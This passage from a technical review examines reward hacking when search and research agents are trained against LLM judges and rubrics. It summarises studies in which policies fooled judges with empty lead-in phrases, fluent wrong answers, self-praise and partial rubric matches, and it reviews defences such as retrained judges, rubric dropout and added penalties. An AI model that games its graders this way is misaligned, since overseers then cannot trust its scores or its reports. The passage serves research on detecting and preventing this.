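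No published report appears to describe an agent that learned to copy long passages into its refine blocks. Doing so may have drawbacks, since the agent then has to find the answer in a longer transcript. The version of GRPO that Shi and colleagues used also divides each rollout's update by its length, which weakens the reinforcement of each copied word. Their benchmark results don't suggest much harm. The 3-billion-parameter base model averaged 0.405 on exact match over seven question sets, compared with 0.312 for its Search-R1 counterpart, and text in the refine blocks can't inflate that score directly. But the model could score well even if those blocks copied far more than they needed to. Comparing their length with that of the retrieved passages over the course of training would show whether they did.

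Capping the block's length would limit whole-passage copying, but it would probably also lead the policy to fill the block with names. The length penalty in *MaskSearch* had this effect on final answers.

### When the user wants a quotation

Copying is sometimes appropriate. Someone who asks what a contract says about late payment, how a statute defines "employee" or what dose a label recommends may need the exact words, because a paraphrase could change the meaning. Copying can also be a way to reduce hallucination, and Pham and colleagues mention a 2026 method by Long and colleagues that trains models to copy more for this reason. They also cite an older study of generative search engines in which more precise citations were associated with more copying and with answers that people found less useful.

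Their own reward would discourage a correct quotation from a statute as strongly as a fabricated claim. This reward suits ELI5, one of their test sets, where a good answer has to explain something in new words, but it would be a poor choice for a legal research agent. GopherCite handles this better by separating the claim from the quoted passage, so the quotation can be verbatim even though the answer is not. The reward then needs to check that the passage is short and relevant to the question. If it exempted anything in quotation marks from a copy penalty, a policy could avoid the penalty by putting the whole report in quotation marks.

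## Writing what the judge model rewards

Several of the remedies described so far use a judge model for part of the scoring. A judge avoids the known weaknesses of string matching, but its own weaknesses are harder to predict because its prompt doesn't show which bad answers it will accept. An agent can still learn to produce those answers during training, because GRPO reinforces any answer the judge scores above the group's average.

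The risk of reward hacking depends partly on whether the judge has a gold answer. If the gold answer is "Elena Marsh", the judge only needs to check whether the policy named the same person. A judge that scores a report on a lighthouse's history without a gold answer has to rely on its own knowledge and on how convincing the report looks.

### Empty phrases accepted as answers

A judge model can make gross errors even when it has the correct answer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, describe a training run in which Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judged each answer against a reference. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. It had stopped solving problems and wrote only phrases that introduce a solution, which the judge kept marking correct. The researchers call this a collapse, but it is also clearly reward hacking, because the policy earned reward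 for worthless answers.

They then gave ten replies without content, some of them only punctuation, to a range of judges. The questions covered mathematics and general reasoning and didn't involve search. The table shows how often each judge accepted the replies on one of the five question sets.

| Judge | Average over the ten replies | Most successful reply |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 70B | 66.2% | 79.7% |
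| Qwen2.5, 72B | 51.4% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 28.9% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 9.0% | 15.7% |
| GPT-o1 | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| Claude 4 | 0.7% | 4.1% |
| Retrained Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.0% | 0.0% |

To make the retrained judges, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write solutions to 20,000 problems, kept only the first sentence of each and labelled it incorrect. They added these sentences to 160,000 ordinary examples and fine-tuned two Qwen models on the combined set. None of the added sentences matched the ten test replies, so the judges hadn't memorised the test. The larger judge, with 32 billion parameters, still accepted one of the replies 5.1% of the time on another question set. Retraining didn't make the smaller judge too strict, since its agreement with human labels was 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement.

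Simpler defences were less reliable. Asking the judge to reason before giving its verdict, or taking a majority vote over several verdicts, sometimes made the problem worse. Removing the question from the judge's prompt helped considerably, perhaps because a judge that sees the question starts solving it and then grades its own solution.

*MaskSearch* used the same 72-billion-parameter judge and reported stable training. Its detailed judge prompt and short gold answers may have made empty replies easier to reject. Or the policy may have written such replies too rarely for training to reinforce them.

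### Which exploit a policy finds first

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested this idea. They define a pattern's exposure as the number of rewarded responses it can be expected to produce per training step:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times \text{FPR}$$

A pattern's exposure is *N* × *p* × FPR, where *N* is the number of responses per step, *p* is the share of them that follow the pattern, and FPR, the false-positive rate, is how often the judge accepts those that do. Suppose a search agent produces 256 responses per step. It writes one empty phrase in 2% of them, and the judge accepts that phrase 30% of the time, so its exposure is about 1.5. It writes another in 0.5% of them, and the judge accepts that one 90% of the time, so its exposure is about 1.2. The first phrase should spread sooner, even though the second has three times the false-positive rate.

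Lyu and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems, using seven judges that compared its answers with a reference. In most runs, they first planted 14 kinds of empty or misleading answer in the model's fine-tuning examples, at three frequencies. An exploit took hold in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first pattern to take hold was the one with the highest exposure. It also had the highest false-positive rate in 6 of those runs and the highest starting frequency in 2.

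A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor predictor of whether the policy would exploit it. A judge fine-tuned as a verifier had an accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.933 for the original model. Yet on hard problems, the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original model in only one.

Exploits appeared only when the training problems were hard, which meant the untrained policy had solved them once or twice in eight attempts. On these problems, an exploit that the judge accepts is often the only rewarded response in its group. Search agents also train on questions that most of their rollouts get wrong, so this finding probably applies to them too.

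In four further runs, a rule blocked one of the known exploits, and each time the policy found another. Exposure had correctly predicted the new exploit in three of the four runs. The first exploit can also give way to a worse one. In the invented example, the average reward approaches 0.3 once the first phrase fills most of a group. The second phrase, accepted 90% of the time, then has a positive advantage and can take over if the policy still writes it.

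Without planting, only 19 of the policy's 174,760 responses followed any of the 14 patterns. Even if a judge accepted all of them, that would give about 0.03 rewarded responses per step. The patterns that took hold had first been rewarded at least 234 times, which would take more than 8,000 steps at that rate. This may well be why *MaskSearch* had no trouble with a judge that is so easy to fool. The exact numbers won't transfer to search, since they depend on the batch size and the model. But developers can estimate a search agent's exposure in the same way, by sampling its answers before training and testing the judge on the odd ones. Fine-tuning examples are worth checking too, because any that a lenient judge selected could plant such patterns by accident.

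### Convincing wrong answers

When the judge has no gold answer, the policy can earn reward with wrong solutions instead of empty phrases. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small Qwen models on school mathematics with judges that saw the problem and the solution but not the gold answer. The policies learned to write fluent solutions with mistakes in them. One judge accepted a solution in which every step was correct except the last sum, where the policy wrote 31 instead of 41.

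The table shows results for the policy with 0.5 billion parameters. The second column measures how well the judge could tell right answers from wrong ones before training, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The third gives the share of wrong answers that the judge rated highly enough to pass.

| Judge | Judge quality | Wrong answers accepted, before and late in training | Policy's accuracy, before and after 150 steps |
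|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 0.740 | 45% → 99% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 0.844 | 27% → 86% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.885 | 16% → 47% | 33% → 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.842 | 28% → 76% | 33% → 30% |
| OLMo 2, 7B | 0.829 | 27% → 89% | 33% → 21% |

Larger judges from the same family were harder to fool, but judges of similar size from different families differed widely in how easily they were fooled. Across all 12 combinations of policy and judge, policies tended to fool better judges less thoroughly (rank correlation −0.69). When Wang rewarded correct answers instead of the judge's verdicts, the smaller policy didn't improve detectably either, so its flat accuracy under the best judge may be due to the short training. The drop to 9% under the weakest judge is much harder to explain by short training.

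Another theory is that the pace of hacking depends on how much stronger the judge is than the policy. Wang planned two comparisons to test this, and both contradicted it. In one, the 3-billion-parameter judge had a larger advantage over its policy than the 7-billion-parameter judge had over a bigger policy, but it was hacked 3.5 times sooner. Twelve combinations of judge and policy are too few to settle the question, and only one included a judge smaller than the policy.

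These were short mathematics solutions, and a judge could in principle have checked every step. Checking a research report also requires its sources, which the rubric judge in *DR Tulu* doesn't receive, so the problem could be worse for reports. A stronger judge should still help.

### Errors that spread to new questions

A judge's errors can also change how the policy treats questions it never saw in training. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained models with 7 and 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions from memory or say "I don't know". An answer the judge accepted earned 1, a rejected answer earned 0, and "I don't know" earned 0.5. Their main judge accepted so many wrong answers at its default setting that the policies learned to answer every question, so the researchers made the judges stricter.

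A stricter judge rejected many correct answers, some of them systematically. The 750 training questions included 12 about the capitals of former states that the Llama model answered correctly, and the judge rejected 11 of those answers. After training, the model said "I don't know" when asked for 98% of the 187 former-state capitals it had previously known. When the researchers blocked that phrase, the model correctly answered 94% of the questions it had refused, so it still knew most of the capitals.

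To confirm the cause, Yue and Vance edited only those 12 verdicts by hand. When the other verdicts were lenient, the model refused to name 5% of known capitals with all 12 set to accept and 90% with all 12 set to reject. Errors about single answers mostly did not spread to other questions. A judge accepted its own policy's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did on training questions, but only 3 points more often on new ones.

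The problem didn't show up in overall scores, since policies trained with these judges refused about as many known answers in total as policies trained with equally strict random rejections. A majority vote of five judges didn't help, because the judges tended to reject the same correct answers. Showing the judge the reference answer prevented the loss completely, and so did using a much stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, without references. Replacing the judge with a reward for matching the majority answer among the untrained model's samples preserved about nine in ten of the capitals.

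None of these models could search. The nearest equivalent among search agents is one trained to decline questions it can't answer. A judge with no gold answers and out-of-date knowledge might reject the agent's correct answers about recent events. The agent could then learn to decline such questions even when a search would have answered them. This is a guess, but developers could test it by measuring how often the agent declines questions about recent events and how often it declines other questions.

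The policy also carried the rewarded form of answer over to new questions. When the reward favoured long answers, its answers to these questions were longer in all eight runs. Style may be the easiest thing for a policy to learn from a judge because it doesn't depend on the question, and long reports leave the most room for it.

### Gaming a rubric

Rubrics are meant to reduce this problem by replacing one broad verdict with many specific ones. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested how well this works on medical and science questions, without search. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, they had three frontier models check the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met.

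With the weak judge, the share of new credits that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. With the stronger judge, the share didn't rise, staying between 15% and 28%. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the stronger judge kept improving.

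Both judges made the same kinds of mistake. They passed answers that met only part of a criterion, treated unstated points as stated, or accepted material that was only roughly on topic. For example, a report that only names Elena Marsh might pass a criterion that requires both the name of the lighthouse's designer and evidence for it. Writing each requirement as a separate criterion would address the first kind of mistake, which accounted for 36% of the cases.

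A stronger judge can't fix a rubric that leaves something out. After training with the stronger judge, frontier models that used the rubric preferred the trained policy's answers, but those that judged without it preferred the untrained model's. The trained policy covered more of the listed points, but its answers became less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Every criterion in these datasets had a positive weight, so extra claims could earn credit, and false claims weren't penalized unless a criterion covered them. Token recall also rewards extra claims without penalizing false ones.

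In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced a flaw into the reward to study how a policy learns to exploit it. They added 0.5 to a rubric score whenever a second judge detected a chosen feature, such as self-praise, certain words or a particular format. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478. It tended to start sooner when good answers contained the feature more often early in training. The self-praise bonus reduced the final HealthBench score from 47.4 to 36.1. These runs didn't involve search either, but in research reports the first features to spread might be ones that usually accompany good work, such as clear headings or a confident summary.

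The closest evidence from a search agent is in *DR Tulu*, which compares an agent trained directly from Qwen3-8B with one trained from a version fine-tuned on example rollouts. The first earned the higher training reward but did much worse on the benchmarks, and it also made many more tool calls.

Reward hacking is only one of the explanations the developers offer. The benchmarks use different criteria from the training rubrics, and mostly different judges. The developers also suggest that a weaker starting model may produce groups with no good report, so the judge would choose between bad reports based on superficial features, which GRPO would then reinforce. Among runs from the same starting model, higher training reward usually came with better benchmark scores. The reward is therefore more useful for following one run than for choosing between agents trained from different starting models.

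### Changing the criteria during training

A policy can learn to exploit a criterion more easily if the same criterion applies at every step. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, therefore leave out a random selection of the criteria at each step. If $m_k$ is 1 for a criterion that stays and 0 for one that doesn't, the reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_k m_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k m_k w_k}$$

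All rollouts for a question are scored on the same selection of criteria, so their scores remain comparable. Suppose two reports differ only in that one has a tidy summary, which satisfies a criterion about organisation. If each step drops half of the criteria, the summary gives no advantage in about half of the steps. A report that is better on six criteria will almost always keep some of its lead.

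Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on medical and science rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that costs at least 20 times as much, score the same answers on separate benchmarks. Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter model's medical score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while its score from GPT-4o-mini rose to 72%. The table shows Claude's scores for this model. The reweighting method gives more weight to criteria on which the rollouts differ most.

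| Training | Medical, best | Medical, steps 400–600 | Science, best | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All criteria | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% left out | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% left out | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |
| Reweighting | 31.0 | 27.0 | Not tested | Not tested |

Dropout made little difference to the best score but slowed the decline that followed. Even with half of the criteria left out, the science score fell 16.4 points from its peak by step 600, compared with 21.5 without dropout. Stopping the run at the peak would have prevented more of the decline than dropout did, if the developers could afford the stronger judge needed to find the peak. Dropout worked better when similar criteria were removed together, because otherwise a near-duplicate of a removed criterion could keep rewarding the same trick.

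The poor result for reweighting may point to a weakness in the evolving rubrics in *DR Tulu*, which keep the added criteria whose scores vary most between rollouts. If a policy has begun to exploit a criterion, some rollouts will use the trick and others won't, so the criterion's scores may vary enough for it to be kept. But evolving rubrics can also add a criterion that penalizes the trick, which reweighting can't do. The experiments also used different tasks, so the comparison is only suggestive.

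The evidence for adding penalties is better. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained models for counselling and creative writing on a reward model, which predicts human preferences. Every five steps, another language model examined 32 rollouts and could propose a penalty for a behaviour that seemed to be earning undeserved reward. Over the last 50 of 200 training steps, benchmark scores with the penalties averaged 3.84 for counselling and 60.8 for writing, compared with 3.39 and 56.0 with the reward model alone. Unlike dropout, the penalties also raised the best scores. The judge in these runs could detect faults from the text alone, such as the same opening in most replies, but an unsupported claim in a search report would be harder to detect.

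### Checking a search agent with a second judge

A second judge not used in training can show when the first judge's scores stop reflecting quality. Yang and colleagues tracked both judges' scores throughout training. No published search-agent study appears to have done the same, but two provide partial checks.

Wan and colleagues trained with a cheap judge that disagreed with their stronger evaluation judge on only 28 of 1,176 answers. A manual check of those 28 found that the training judge had wrongly accepted 4 and wrongly rejected 11, while the evaluation judge was wrong about the other 13. Wrong acceptances are the errors a policy can exploit, and 4 give it little opportunity. However, the two judges come from the same model family and could share mistakes that this comparison would miss, and the runs lasted only 320 steps.

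*DR Tulu* reports benchmark scores that help test whether a report-writing agent mainly learned to exploit its training judge. ResearchQA uses the same judge model as the training runs, and the other three benchmarks use different ones. If the agent had mainly learned to exploit that judge, ResearchQA should show an unusually large gain. Reinforcement learning raised the ResearchQA score by 7.2 points and the other scores by 16.0, 14.7 and 6.4. The benchmarks differ in other ways, but this pattern makes it unlikely that most of the improvement came from exploiting one judge. The method also worked without a strong judge. After 1,000 steps, an agent trained with Qwen3-8B as both judge and rubric writer averaged 58.3, compared with 59.6 for the version that used GPT models and 53.9 before reinforcement learning.

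A second judge model can have the same biases as the first. In the experiments with planted flaws, one policy trained to praise itself scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, a general test graded by another language model, while the version without the bonus scored 8.5. The self-praising policy's score on a stricter test of following instructions had fallen from 33.3 to 23.7. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a similar failure in a self-improving agent that looks for defects. The agent's score rose because its output matched the judge's phrasing, but its precision in finding defects didn't change.

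Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning sign that doesn't require a second judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sample answers, and measure how much less probable those answers are when the rubric is removed. This gap should shrink as the policy learns to meet the rubric unprompted. In all four of their runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the scores given by the frontier models peaked. The training judge's score kept rising almost to the end, so they could not have used it to decide when to stop training.

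Some toolkits combine a judge with fixed rules. *AgentTune* (2026), a training toolkit for agents that use tools, varies the judge's prompt at random and caps the score at 0.2 if an answer shares no vocabulary with the retrieved text. It reports no test of how well these defences work. The cap should prevent an empty phrase from scoring highly, but an agent could avoid it by copying a few words from any search result.
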